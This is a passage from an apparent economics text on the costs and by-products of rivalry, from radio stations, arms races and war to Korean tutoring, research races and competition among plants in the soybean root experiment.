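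The 1999 model also treated all local stations as equally close substitutes. *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets* (Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel, 2015) dropped that assumption, since a country music station takes fewer listeners from a news station than from another country music station. In its data from 163 markets in 2001, 74 per cent of stations were surplus to what stations and advertisers needed under the old assumption. Once the model distinguished between formats, the figure fell to 50–60 per cent in most formats. In a version that distinguished stations only by format, the average market had 19.6 stations and needed 9.8.

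Berry and colleagues then asked whether listeners' losses could reverse the result. Closing the surplus stations would make stations and advertisers $1.8 billion a year better off, but radio would lose 6 million listeners. Each lost listener would have to value a year of radio at $299 to cancel the gain. Berry and colleagues concluded that listeners probably do not value the stations that highly, since a basic satellite radio subscription cost about $174 a year.

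This comparison is misleading. The 6 million is the fall in the average number of people listening at any moment between 6 a.m. and midnight. One listener in that average represents about 6,550 hours of listening a year, so the $299 is less than 5 cents an hour. A satellite subscriber who listens for two hours a day pays about 24 cents an hour. Satellite radio is a premium product, but the gap between the hourly figures is wide enough that listeners' losses could outweigh the whole gain.

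Berry and colleagues also calculate that listeners' losses would cancel the gain if the average New Yorker aged 12 or over valued access to all the city's stations at about $44 a year. They consider that a large sum, but it is only a quarter of the price of the satellite subscription. The evidence that there are too many stations is therefore strong if only stations and advertisers count, but weak if listeners count too.

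Berry and Waldfogel later found, however, that a wave of mergers after a 1996 change in the law reduced the number of radio stations but increased the variety of programmes. Owners of two stations gain little when one takes listeners from the other, so they have a reason to make them different.

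## Arms races between states and between households

Unlike a fisher who buys a second boat, a government that buys more tanks usually wants to weaken a rival's position. The rival can undo the gain by buying tanks of its own. An arms race is a series of such matched increases, whose effects largely cancel out. If two neighbours have 100 tanks each and both buy 100 more, each has spent money without becoming stronger relative to the other.

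Algeria and Morocco, long at odds over Western Sahara, may be in such a race. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that compiles military budgets, reports that Algeria raised its military spending by 11 per cent in 2025 and Morocco raised its by 6.6 per cent. Algeria now spends 8.8 per cent of its national output on its armed forces, up from 5.7 per cent in 2016.

Some military spending prevents a larger loss. If an invasion would cost a country 100, and spending 10 on defence deters a hostile neighbour, the 10 is well spent. But the same army can also be part of an arms race. If two countries could each halve their forces without making an attack more tempting to either, half of each country's spending only offsets the other's. A country that disarmed alone might lose everything, so each has good reason to keep up the wasteful half of its spending.

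### Guns and butter

In the "guns and butter" model, force alone determines who consumes what people produce. Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas did much to develop it, although Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, trace the idea to a neglected 1954 book by Trygve Haavelmo. Each of n equal sides has resources R and divides them between arms, G, and consumer goods, or "butter". All the butter goes into one pool, and the sides fight a Tullock contest for it. Side i can expect to consume

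[G_i^r / ΣG_j^r] × Σ(R − G_j)

Moving one unit of resources from butter to arms shrinks the pool by 1. The side that does this expected to get only 1/n of that unit, so its cost is 1/n. If all sides have the same arms, the extra unit raises its chance of winning by r(n−1)/(n²G), and the pool is worth n(R−G). In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

r(n−1)(R−G)/(nG) = 1/n

Solving for the share of resources that goes to arms gives

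G/R = r(n−1) / (1 + r(n−1))

With two sides, 100 units each and r = 1, each side spends 50 on arms and expects to consume 50. Without arms, each could consume 100. Neither can gain by disarming alone. A side that cut its arms from 50 to 25 would enlarge the pool from 100 to 125, but its chance of winning would fall from a half to a third, so it would expect to consume only about 42.

| Number of sides | Arms share, r = 0.5 | Arms share, r = 1 |
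|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% |
| 100 | 98% | 99% |

Even at r = 0.5, 100 sides spend nearly everything they have on arms, because each can expect to keep only 1 per cent of anything extra it produces. At the same r, rivals for a fixed prize spend less than half of it.

A richer side doesn't necessarily win more. If one side starts with 120 and the other with 80, both still spend 50 on arms at r = 1, and each expects half of the pool. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. High productivity can even be a handicap. If the two sides have equal resources but one can turn each unit into four times as much butter, that side gives up more butter for every weapon, so it buys half as many weapons as its rival and wins only a third of the time. Garfinkel and Skaperdas caution that the paradox may not hold when the two sides' contributions to production complement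 each other.

Hirshleifer (1995) concludes in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* that such a system can last only if fighting is not too decisive and incomes stay above the minimum for survival. At r = 1, ten sides with 100 units each would consume 10 each. If each needs 20 to survive, the system will either collapse or give way to something more organised, such as a hierarchy.

### Why most states spend far less

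World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, according to SIPRI, after 11 consecutive years of growth. That was 2.5 per cent of world output. The model predicts 50 per cent at r = 1 with two equal sides, and more than 99 per cent with as many equal sides as there are countries.

One reason for the gap is that defence is usually easier than conquest. The model can allow for this by having each side defend its own butter and raid the other's, with weapons k times as effective in defence as in attack. At r = 1, two equal sides then spend 2/(3 + k) of their resources on arms. By an old military rule of thumb, attackers need three times the defenders' strength. Setting k = 3 to match this lowers the arms share from a half, its value when k = 1, to a third. The share would fall to 2.5 per cent only if weapons were 77 times as effective in defence as in attack, so the advantage of defence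 can explain only part of the gap.

The small share of a modern economy that an invader can seize probably matters more. An army can hold an oilfield, but engineers may flee or refuse to work. *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2021) uses a version of the model in which two rivals dispute only an insecure part of their output. If each side is certain to keep the rest, the arms share at r = 1 is half of the insecure share. Military spending of 2.5 per cent of output would then be consistent with 5 per cent of output being open to seizure.

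Alliances reduce the number of sides. If ten countries formed two equal blocs whose members never fought each other, the predicted arms share would fall from 90 to 50 per cent. NATO's 32 members account for 55 per cent of the world's military spending, and few of them arm against one another.

Trade gives both sides a reason to keep the peace, because war would interrupt it. But a disputed oilfield is worth more to a country that can export the oil, so trade can also lead rivals to arm more heavily. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that the extra arming can cost more than the trade is worth. Bargaining can prevent a war without preventing an arms race, because the better-armed side can demand a better deal.

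Spending can approach the model's predictions when a country is fighting for survival. Ukraine spent 3.7 per cent of its output on its armed forces in 2016 and 40 per cent in 2025. Russia, which faces no comparable threat of conquest, spent 7.5 per cent that year.

### What wars have cost

The economic historian Philip Hoffman estimates that early modern European rulers typically spent 40 to 80 per cent of their budgets on armies and navies. In France during the Thirty Years War, the figure reached about 95 per cent, including subsidies to allies and debts from earlier wars. But these budgets were small relative to national income. If taxes took a tenth of national income, a ruler who spent 60 per cent of the budget on war used 6 per cent of national income.

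By the twentieth century, states could spend a far larger share of national income on war. According to Mark Harrison's figures, military spending in 1943 was 42 per cent of national income in the United States, 55 per cent in Britain and 70 per cent in Germany.

Wars also destroy output directly. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compares 60 economies before and after the wars that began between 1870 and 2023. In a war of average intensity, output in the country where the fighting took place fell by almost 10 per cent relative to its earlier trend. The estimate depends on which wars are included. A 2024 draft about large wars between states reported a drop of 30 per cent, and the September 2024 draft reported 20 per cent. The final version adds civil and colonial wars, most of which are smaller.

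The average war is also much worse than a typical one. Federle and colleagues measure a war's intensity as the share of the local population killed, wounded, missing or captured. The mean across all wars is 1.65 per cent, but the median is 0.15 per cent, because a few catastrophic wars raise the mean.

Each year, a country has about a 6 per cent chance of a war on its territory. Multiplying this by the 10 per cent drop gives an average loss of about 0.6 per cent of output a year, a quarter of what the world now spends on its armed forces. The true average is probably higher, since output often stays low after the fighting stops.

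Some of the damage falls on countries that are not in the war. Federle and colleagues find that output falls by about 2 per cent in a country that traded heavily with the war zone. This loss counts as outside harm, h, in the loss identity. According to a projection based on their earlier work and published by the German science news service idw, Russia's invasion of Ukraine would cost Ukraine about $120 billion in lost output by 2026, and countries that were not fighting about $250 billion. The projection also put the damage to Ukraine's buildings, machinery and other capital at more than $950 billion.

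Output is a poor measure of what people lose in a war. Output does not fall on average in countries that fight abroad, presumably because military orders keep their factories busy. But shells don't raise anyone's standard of living, and output figures don't include the loss of life.

The Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank, estimates more broadly that violence had an economic impact of about $20 trillion in 2024, or 11.6 per cent of world output. Spending on armed forces and internal security makes up nearly three-quarters of this, and the rest includes homicide, other crime and the effects of war.

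This figure is too high as an estimate of what rivalry destroys. It counts all spending on soldiers and police as a cost of violence, without subtracting the losses they prevent. It also counts direct costs twice, because it assumes that each dollar moved to peaceful uses would generate another dollar of economic activity. That might happen in a slump, but in a fully employed economy, the main gain from dismissing a soldier is whatever the soldier would produce in another job. Counting direct costs only once would cut the total by more than a third. The figure also includes homicides, many of which have nothing to do with a contest over a prize.

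### Why states fight when they could bargain

Wars are puzzling because both sides could usually do better by agreeing in advance to the likely result. Suppose two countries dispute a province worth 100. Country A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A can then expect 50 from a war and B 30, so both would do better with any division that gives A between 50 and 70. The range is 20 wide because a deal avoids the two sides' combined losses of 20.

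Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that many standard accounts don't explain why the two sides fail to find a deal that both would prefer to war. These accounts explain why a leader might think a war worth fighting, or note that no world government prevents one. Fearon considers three reasons why bargains fail.

Each side has **private information** about its strength and resolve, and a reason to exaggerate them. Suppose B thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that A is strong, with an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, and a 75 per cent chance that A is weak, with a 40 per cent chance of winning. A strong A will reject anything below 70, while a weak A will accept 30. If B offers 70, it avoids war and keeps 30. If it offers 30, it keeps 70 when A is weak and expects 10 from the war when A is strong, for an average of 55. B will therefore offer 30 and accept a 25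 per cent risk of war. A strong A cannot prevent this just by announcing its strength, because a weak A would make the same announcement.

In a **commitment problem**, the sides know of a deal that both prefer but can't trust each other to keep it. Suppose A's chance of winning a war over a province will fall from 60 to 30 per cent over the next decade. B would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but once it is stronger, it will have a strong incentive to demand more. If most of the province's value lies in the future, no concession that B makes now can compensate A for those later demands, so A may attack while it still has the advantage. Fearon therefore attributes preventive wars to the lack of a binding promise, not to the shift in power alone.

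Some prizes are hard to share, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon finds this the least convincing of the three reasons for war, because the winner could pay the loser or concede on another issue. When leaders claim that a territory cannot be divided, the obstacle is often their domestic politics.

Fearon's analysis treats each state as a single rational actor and sets aside leaders who gain from a war while soldiers and taxpayers bear the costs. Fearon considers such cases very important in practice. The bargain becomes harder to reach if A's ruler would bear none of the war's cost of 10 and B would have to pay the ruler personally to keep the peace.

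Garfinkel and Skaperdas give a reason why caring about the future can make rivals more likely to fight, contrary to what people often expect. Two sides that settle their dispute every year must also arm every year to protect their bargaining positions. A victory might end that expense, so a patient state has more to gain from fighting than an impatient one.

### Households that compete for rank

Families can get into arms races too. Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in 1976 for things whose value depends on how they compare with what other people have. For example, a degree is less help in getting a job once every applicant has one. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everybody stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

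The economist Robert Frank argues that people care about rank more for some goods than for others. He suggests that most people would choose a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 over a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But they would choose four weeks' holiday where others have six over two weeks where others have one. If so, people will spend too much on houses and take too little time off.

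Competition for rank does not always use up resources. When parents bid up the price of a house near a good school, the extra money is a transfer to the seller. When they pay for extra lessons, they use up teachers' working hours and children's evenings.

### Private tutoring in South Korea

South Korean families spend heavily on private tutors and *hagwons* (private after-school academies). The Financial News' *Households Earning 8 Million Won a Month Spend 662,000 Won* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at 27.5 trillion won, or roughly 1 per cent of the country's output. About three-quarters of pupils took part, at an average cost of 604,000 won a month (a little over $400).

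This was 5.7 per cent less than in 2024, when spending reached a record 29.2 trillion won after four years of increases, according to The Asia Business Daily. The education ministry attributes the fall to its after-school programmes and televised lessons. The main teachers' federation thinks that families ran out of money, The Financial News (2026) reports. The fall in the number of pupils is only part of the explanation, because spending per pupil also fell, by 3.5 per cent.

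*Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (Kim, Tertilt and Yum, 2023) tested whether families spend more on tutoring because others do. Several provinces had ordered hagwons (private tutoring schools) to close at 10 or 11 p.m. instead of midnight. This mainly affected richer families, whose children were more likely to be there late at night. When the richest 15 per cent of families spent 10 per cent less on tutoring, poorer families also cut back, by about 0.5 per cent of their household spending. This was a substantial cut, since tutoring had taken up about 6 per cent of their budgets. However, the result is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for changes that affected all provinces in the same year.

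Kim and colleagues then built a model in which parents decide how many children to have and how much to spend on each child's education. Their satisfaction from a child's education depends on

log(h − χH)

Here h is the child's skill as an adult, H is the average skill of the top 15 per cent of children, and χ measures how much parents care about how h compares with H. When other parents buy more tutoring, H rises and h − χH shrinks, so an extra unit of skill becomes more valuable. Parents respond by spending more on each child, and some have fewer children because each one costs more. The pressure is greatest on poor families, whose children are furthest below H.

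When Kim and colleagues set χ to zero, the average number of children per woman rises by 28 per cent, from 1.92 to 2.45. The share of income spent on each child's education falls by 63 per cent among the poorest fifth of families and by 38 per cent among the richest fifth. These figures describe women born between 1970 and 1975, so they do not directly explain why Korea's fertility rate, which estimates lifetime births from the birth rates of a single year, had fallen to 0.78 by 2022.

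In the model, the best policy for the current generation of parents is a 22 per cent tax on private education and a monthly allowance of about $61 per child. This policy reduces spending on each child's education by 39 per cent and raises the number of births by 11 per cent. It benefits parents as much as a 1.2 per cent increase in their lifetime consumption would.

But Kim and colleagues find that this policy leaves later generations less skilled and, on average, worse off, because they assume that all tutoring builds useful skills. They acknowledge that much preparation for the national entrance exam may only improve test-taking. If so, b, the useful by-product of the spending, would be smaller, and a tax would do less harm to later generations.

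The effect on births also depends on what parents are competing for. In a second version of the model, where children compete for a limited number of university places, a 20 per cent tax on private education reduces the birth rate by 1 per cent. The tax weakens the competition but also makes each child's education more expensive, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

A study described in The Asia Business Daily found that private lessons in mathematics raised a pupil's chance of reaching the top tier of school grades by 56 per cent. When the top tier has a fixed number of places, every pupil who moves into it pushes another out, so tutoring could have this effect even if it taught nothing of lasting use. The case for tutoring looks weaker still for the youngest children. Nearly half of Korean children under six receive some private education, yet a childcare research institute found that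 it had minimal effects on achievement, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Childcare Policy Institute "Minimal Academic Achievement Effects of Private Education for Infants and Toddlers"*.

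## What rivalry produces: innovation and consumer gains

The net loss from rivalry, s(d − b) + h, can be much smaller than the gross amount rivals spend on tutors, trading links or lobbyists. A contest in which rivals spend as much as the prize is worth does little harm if the prize is small compared with what customers receive, and a race to invent something can leave society better off.

### Mobile licences and mobile customers

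The companies that competed for American mobile-phone licences stood to gain only a small part of the value of mobile service. Most of it goes to customers as consumer surplus, the difference between what they would be willing to pay and what they do pay. In *A welfare analysis of spectrum allocation policies*, Hazlett and Muñoz (2009) estimated this surplus at $150 billion a year or more. The government had raised a total of $53 billion from all the wireless licences it had ever sold, including those for other uses.

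The two figures are further apart than they look, because companies paid the $53 billion once and customers gain the $150 billion every year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a single payment of $53 billion is equivalent to about $2.6 billion a year, which is less than 2 per cent of the customers' annual gain.

Auction revenue understates what mobile licences were worth to companies, because the government gave the first ones away. Hazlett and Muñoz also cite older studies in which customers' annual surplus was at least ten times the companies', which means companies received at most 9 per cent of the total surplus. If rivals had used up 38 per cent of the companies' share, the same proportion as applicants did in the licence lotteries, the loss would have been about 3.5 per cent of the total surplus.

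Customers would have gained about as much if the government had given the same licences to other competent firms, so the customers' surplus is not a by-product of the contest for licences. That surplus lowers the contested share, s, but does not raise b.

A badly designed contest can still destroy value that the contestants aren't competing for. In an American auction that ended in 1996, the government offered small companies discounts and cheap loans. They bid more than twice what others had paid for similar licences the year before, and most soon declared bankruptcy. While lawyers argued over who owned the licences, nearly a sixth of the airwaves set aside for mobile phones went largely unused until 2004. Hazlett and Muñoz estimate that this cost consumers $67 billion between 1997 and 2003, more than the government had raised from all its licence sales. The loss to consumers is outside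 harm, h, in the loss identity.

### How little innovators keep

A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something can leave its price unchanged and keep the saving as profit, until rivals copy the method and prices fall. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, estimated such profits for American business outside farming and found that innovators kept only a minuscule fraction of the social return. A 2004 version of the paper puts the share at about 2.2 per cent. Firms at first keep about 7 per cent of the gain from an innovation, and that profit then shrinks by about 20 per cent a year.

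Suppose an innovation saves 100 a year for ever, and the innovator receives 7 in the first year and a fifth less each year after that. At a discount rate of 9 per cent, the innovator's profits are worth about 26 today and the whole saving about 1,210, so the innovator gets 2.2 per cent of the value. At 5 per cent, that share falls to 1.4 per cent, because more of the value lies in the distant future, when the innovator earns almost nothing.

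This estimate is rough for two reasons. Some productivity growth comes from sources that no firm paid for, such as publicly funded science. Profits are also measured after a firm has paid its researchers, so they could look small because rivals spent most of their gains racing one another, as Posner argued happens with monopoly profits.

Even so, racing could not have consumed most of the gain. At a discount rate of 9 per cent, a year's research that permanently raises output by 1 per cent is worth about 12 per cent of one year's output. American businesses spent less than 2 per cent of national output a year on research in the second half of the twentieth century. Even if that research produced only half of the productivity growth, the gain would have been at least three times the cost.

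### Too much research or too little

We can't tell from these totals whether one more laboratory would be worth its cost. Suppose each laboratory that looks for a new drug spends 30 and has a 50 per cent chance of finding it. The first to succeed earns 100, and if several succeed, each is equally likely to have been first.

| Laboratories | Chance that somebody succeeds | Expected profit of each | Net gain to society if the drug is worth 100 | Net gain to society if the drug is worth 1,000 |
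|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 20 | 470 |
| 2 | 75% | 7.5 | 15 | 690 |
| 3 | 87.5% | −0.8 | −2.5 | 785 |
| 5 | 97% | −10.6 | −53 | 819 |

Two laboratories will enter, whatever the drug is worth to other people, because the second expects to earn 37.5 and spend 30. It expects 25 of those earnings from cases where the first laboratory fails. The other 12.5 comes from cases where both succeed and the second finishes first, which takes the earnings from the first laboratory. The same business-stealing effect leads too many firms to enter a market. If the drug is worth only the 100 that its inventor earns, the second laboratory adds 25 to society's gains but costs 30, so there is too much research.

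The opposite happens when other people gain much more than the inventor. If other firms can learn from the discovery and the total gain is 1,000, the second laboratory adds 250 at a cost of 30. The best number of laboratories is then five. Economists call the benefits to other firms knowledge spillovers.

A firm's research can help other firms that use similar technology and take sales from its competitors. These effects usually occur together and are hard to separate, because firms that sell similar products often use similar technology. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, used the exceptions to tell them apart. They measured how similar two firms' technology was by the kinds of patents they held, and how closely they competed by the industries in which they made their sales. A firm should benefit when another firm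 with similar technology does more research, but lose sales when the extra research comes from a competitor that uses different technology.

Firms may also do more research when their whole field has good prospects, which would make spillovers look larger than they are. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which altered the cost of research for some firms more than others. They found that spillovers outweighed business stealing, and estimated a social return to research of 55 per cent and a private return of 21 per cent.

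Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the data to 2015 and the sample from 705 to 1,985 American firms. In the new sample, a typical firm's annual output was 2.345 times its research stock, the accumulated value of its past research. The returns are

private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 14%

social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 58%

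The 0.015 measures how much a firm's research raises its own output, the 0.043 measures how much it takes from competitors, and the 0.231 measures how much it raises the output of firms working on similar technologies. So about 10 of the 14 percentage points that a firm earns from research are a transfer from its competitors, but research creates far more value than it transfers.

The calculation assumes that all firms are alike in size and in their links to others, and that half of a competitor's loss comes from lower sales and half from lower prices. But the spillover effect would have to be less than a fifth of the estimate to overturn the conclusion that firms do too little research, because only then would the private return exceed the social one. When Lucking and colleagues used only the variation in research spending due to tax credits, the spillover effect on output was slightly larger,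 but the effect on firms' stock-market value fell by two-thirds.

They describe the result as $4 of social benefit for every $1 spent on research. This is a mistake, because the four-to-one ratio compares the social return with the private return, not the benefit with the cost.

An average across firms can also hide wasteful races. Lucking and colleagues report that the original study found the strongest business stealing in pharmaceuticals, arguably because of "me-too" drugs, which closely resemble a competitor's existing medicine.

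### Scientists who rush

Academic scientists compete for the credit that comes with publishing first. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examines what scientists lose by coming second in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Second-place projects were nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top journal, and their papers received 21 per cent fewer citations (Kellogg Insight, 2025). Runners-up therefore keep most of the credit, but they lose enough to make scientists hurry.

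In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested whether hurrying leads to worse science. They used 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. They estimated how promising each protein looked beforehand by predicting its paper's citations from facts researchers knew at the start, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

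Researchers were about 60 per cent more likely to race each other to determine the structure of a promising protein than that of other proteins. The average project took about 21 months, and they finished the promising proteins more than two months sooner. They also worked less carefully on them, and the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Adjusting for the size and complexity of the molecules, which might make promising proteins harder to study, barely changed the result. Hill and Stein also looked at government-funded groups whose job was to map a wide variety of proteins, and who cared less about publishing first. In those groups, quality fell less steeply as a protein's promise rose, which suggests that competition caused much of the decline.

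Hill and Stein gathered more direct evidence in a survey experiment. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly varied whether a competitor was likely. The 309 who responded said they would take 17 months if they were probably alone and 11 if they probably had a rival. With a likely rival, they also planned slightly fewer checks, which lowered an index of careful work by 3.4 per cent. Only about a tenth of the people contacted replied, and their answers were hypothetical. But researchers in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers.

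Later teams usually repair the damage, but doing so is expensive. In one of Hill and Stein's examples, a careful team needs a year to produce a good structure. If it instead publishes a blurred one after six months, the next team has to grow new crystals and spend a full year, so the good structure takes 18 months of work instead of 12. Hill and Stein estimate that such repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

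This measure of the net loss leaves out the value of getting the first results sooner. In an epidemic, getting even a blurred structure two months early might justify repeating the experiment. On the other hand, about 35 per cent of the structures from scientists outside the government-funded mapping groups were less sharp than a proposed standard for drug design, and companies develop fewer drugs from blurred structures.

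### The cost of weak competition

Removing rivalry can destroy value too. Using data from 28 countries between 1999 and 2003, Hazlett and Muñoz found that mobile calls cost more where fewer companies dominated the market, after allowing for other differences. In 2001, Belgium and Greece each sold only three of the four new licences on offer because the minimum price was too high. Hazlett and Muñoz calculated what would have happened if the fourth had been used.

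| Predicted fall in call prices | Belgium | Greece |
|---|---|---|
| The three existing companies share the spare airwaves | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| A fourth company enters and uses them | 4.4% | 3.4% |

The difference between the rows, 3 percentage points in Belgium and a little over 2 in Greece, is the predicted effect of one more competitor. Part of the customers' gain would be a transfer from the existing companies, and the calculation leaves out the cost of building a fourth network. The benefit to society would therefore be smaller than the benefit to customers.

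High prices also misallocate workers and machines across an economy. A firm with a large markup (the gap between its price and the cost of one more unit) produces too little, so some of the people it should have hired make less valuable things elsewhere. *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2020) estimates that eliminating this misallocation would raise American productivity by about 15 per cent, more than a hundred times Harberger's figure of 0.1 per cent for the cost of monopoly. But economists disagree about how to measure markups, since company accounts don't show the cost of one more unit. Some markups also pay for the research that made the product possible.

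Protected firms may also tolerate bad management. James Schmitz showed in a 2005 paper that labour productivity in American and Canadian iron-ore mines hardly changed during the 1970s, when they had little foreign competition. After Brazilian ore threatened their market in the early 1980s, productivity doubled within a few years, largely because the mines dropped restrictive work rules. In a 2007 survey of 732 manufacturers in America, Britain, France and Germany, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen found that firms with fewer competitors tended to be worse managed, although such a survey cannot prove that weak competition was the cause.

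### When by-products exceed the spending

Unlike a ferry licence, an invention doesn't exist until somebody makes it, so the winner's gain counts towards b along with everyone else's. For b to exceed d, the rivals must produce something valuable that people wouldn't have had about as soon anyway, and they must not duplicate too much of one another's work. If a race makes an invention worth 100 a year arrive one year sooner, it creates a value of 100, however long people use the invention.

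Industrial research appears to meet these conditions on average. Price competition meets them easily, since a fare cut uses almost no resources and the pressure to cut costs can make firms more productive. Four other kinds of competition do not meet them, because the extra effort produces little that anyone else can use: lobbying for a licence, entering a licence lottery, racing to trade a few millionths of a second sooner, and racing to fish under a catch limit. It is unclear whether Bitcoin mining, extra radio stations, tutoring or military spending meets them, because nobody has measured the benefits well.

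A contest can pass this test and still have too many contestants. If the drug in the earlier example is worth only 100, two laboratories produce an expected value of 75 and spend 60, so b is 75 per cent and d is 60 per cent. Society gains 15 from their race, but would gain 20 from the first laboratory alone.

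## Waste from competition in plants, animals and microbes

A plant that outgrows its neighbours takes some of their light, and they can get it back only by growing taller. The extra stem uses up growth that could have gone into seeds, much as lobbying uses up working time. No market puts a price on light, so biologists measure the waste in output, such as seeds, offspring or growth per unit of food. The waste is the gap between what a population produces and what it would produce if its members did not compete.

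Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007), in *The tragedy of the commons in evolutionary biology*, favour as a baseline a group whose members share the same interests and do whatever is best for the group. If competition lowers output but the group survives, they call the result a component tragedy. In a collapsing tragedy, competition destroys the resource completely, and the group may die out.

Competition between organisms can also be harmless to the group. If one plant takes all of its neighbour's light and then makes as many seeds as the two would have made together, competition has only transferred light from one plant to the other.

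A third more seed might leave the number of adult plants in a crowded meadow unchanged, because most seedlings there die. The number of seeds or offspring also does not measure how well any organism lives.

### Why plants grow tall

Taller stems do not increase the sunlight that reaches a field. *Plant height and evolutionary games* (Falster and Westoby, 2003) describes the vertical structure of the world's vegetation as inefficient for plant growth and attributes it to arms races.

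Suppose every plant in a field gets enough light to make 10 seeds, and a plant one metre taller than its neighbours takes enough of their light to make 3.2 more. Growing the first metre of stem uses energy that could have made half a seed, the second metre 1 seed, the third 1.5 and so on, because a taller stem also has to be thicker. In a field of five-metre plants, each makes 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 seeds. A six-metre plant among them makes 10 + 3.2 − 10.5 = 2.7, so its descendants spread. Once every plant is six metres tall, none gets extra light and growing the stem takes more energy than making 10 seeds, so the population dies out.

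The University of Texas at Austin's *Competitive games among plants* describes the same outcome for plants that share their light completely. Real plants have some light to themselves, and a taller plant partly shades its own lower leaves. If these effects halve the gain from an extra metre to 1.6 seeds, the plants in the example stop at three metres and make 7 seeds each. The population survives but produces 30 per cent fewer seeds than it would without competition.

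In a 2011 survey of tropical forests, Yadvinder Malhi and colleagues found that wood took about 39 per cent of net growth, with the rest going to leaves, fruit and fine roots. Some of that wood would be useful even without rivals, because a trunk also lifts leaves away from grazing animals and ground fires and helps seeds travel. On the other hand, the figure leaves out the sugar that living wood burns to maintain itself.

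Researchers can't grow a natural forest without competition for comparison, so they use models. *Latitudinal effects on crown shape evolution* (Lindh, Falster and colleagues, 2018) simulated trees from seedling to maturity and let their crown shapes evolve. The shape that evolved was far from the one that would have made the forest most productive.

Trees also compete below ground. *Evolutionarily stable strategy carbon allocation to foliage, wood, and fine roots* (2011) predicted that the main trade-off for competing trees is between fine roots and wood, rather than between either of these and leaves, and data from 152 stands supported this. A forest with less wood may therefore be growing more roots rather than competing less.

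### The soybean experiment

Competition is easier to test in roots than in trunks because an experimenter can grow the same crop with and without a rival. In *Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition*, Gersani, Brown and colleagues (2001) grew some soybean plants alone and others in pairs that shared twice the space and nutrients. The plants that shared grew 85 per cent more root. Those grown alone made 30 per cent more seed, so sharing reduced seed output by 23 per cent. Total plant mass was the same in both groups, so the sharing plants had grown extra roots at the expense of seeds. O'Brien (2009), in *Tragedy of the Commons in the Field*, put the usual loss in such experiments at 20 to 30 per cent.

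Gersani and colleagues had predicted the direction of this result with a model in which a plant with u units of root has a net gain of

(u/x) × H(x) − C(u)

Here x is the total amount of root in the soil, H(x) is what all the roots take up, and C(u) is the resources the plant puts into its own roots. This is a Tullock contest at r = 1, except that the prize grows somewhat as the contestants spend more. Part of what a new root takes up would otherwise have gone to neighbouring plants, just as part of an extra fishing boat's catch would have gone to other boats.

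Cabal (2022), in *Root tragedy of the commons*, reconstructed the model with H(x) = 0.3(1 − e^(−0.25x))/0.25 and C(u) = 0.025u² + 0.025u. The space per plant stays constant, and the equations give these results:

| Plants sharing the soil | Root per plant | Net gain per plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.62 | 0.340 |
| 2 | 3.02 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 3.40 | 0.313 |

Cabal reports the same amounts of root but much lower net gains, 0.233 for two plants and 0.203 for ten. Those figures do not follow from the equations. With two plants, each plant's uptake is worth 0.636, and subtracting 0.303 for its roots leaves 0.333.

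The corrected loss is only 2 per cent for pairs and 8 per cent for groups of ten. It is small because, near the best amount of root, one more unit brings in nearly as much as it uses up. The model also predicts only 15 per cent more root for pairs, far below the 85 per cent in the soybeans. Either extra roots bring in much more in real soil than these illustrative values imply, or something besides competition affected the experiment.

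### The dispute over the controls

Critics have focused on pot size. Each plant in a pair had the same nutrients as a plant growing alone, but its roots could spread through twice as much soil. Plants often grow more roots when they have more room, whether or not they have a competitor. *Challenging the tragedy of the commons in root competition* (2007) found that roots in the smaller, partitioned pots also released substances that slowed their own growth. With activated carbon present, plants in those pots outperformed plants that had a competitor.

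Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *No neighbour-induced increase in root growth of soybean and sunflower*, gave every plant 4.5 litres of soil and separated each pair with either a plastic film or a fine mesh that blocked roots but let water and nutrients through. Soybeans separated by mesh grew no more root than those separated by film and produced about as much seed. Sunflowers separated by mesh were smaller overall, and their root mass was, if anything, lower.

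Cabal replies that this design removes the competition it is supposed to test. Two identical plants use up nutrients at the same rate, so few nutrients should flow across the mesh, and each plant effectively has its own supply. Cabal also defends the original control, arguing that a plant alone in a pot shows how much root is best for that volume of soil, however many plants share it. Two plants in two pots should therefore need no more than twice as much.

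This defence resolves the objection about extra space only if a lone plant grows close to the best amount of root. If confinement stunts its roots, the comparison exaggerates overproduction. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that slow movement through the mesh could explain why they found no effect. They also used a different soybean variety from the first experiment.

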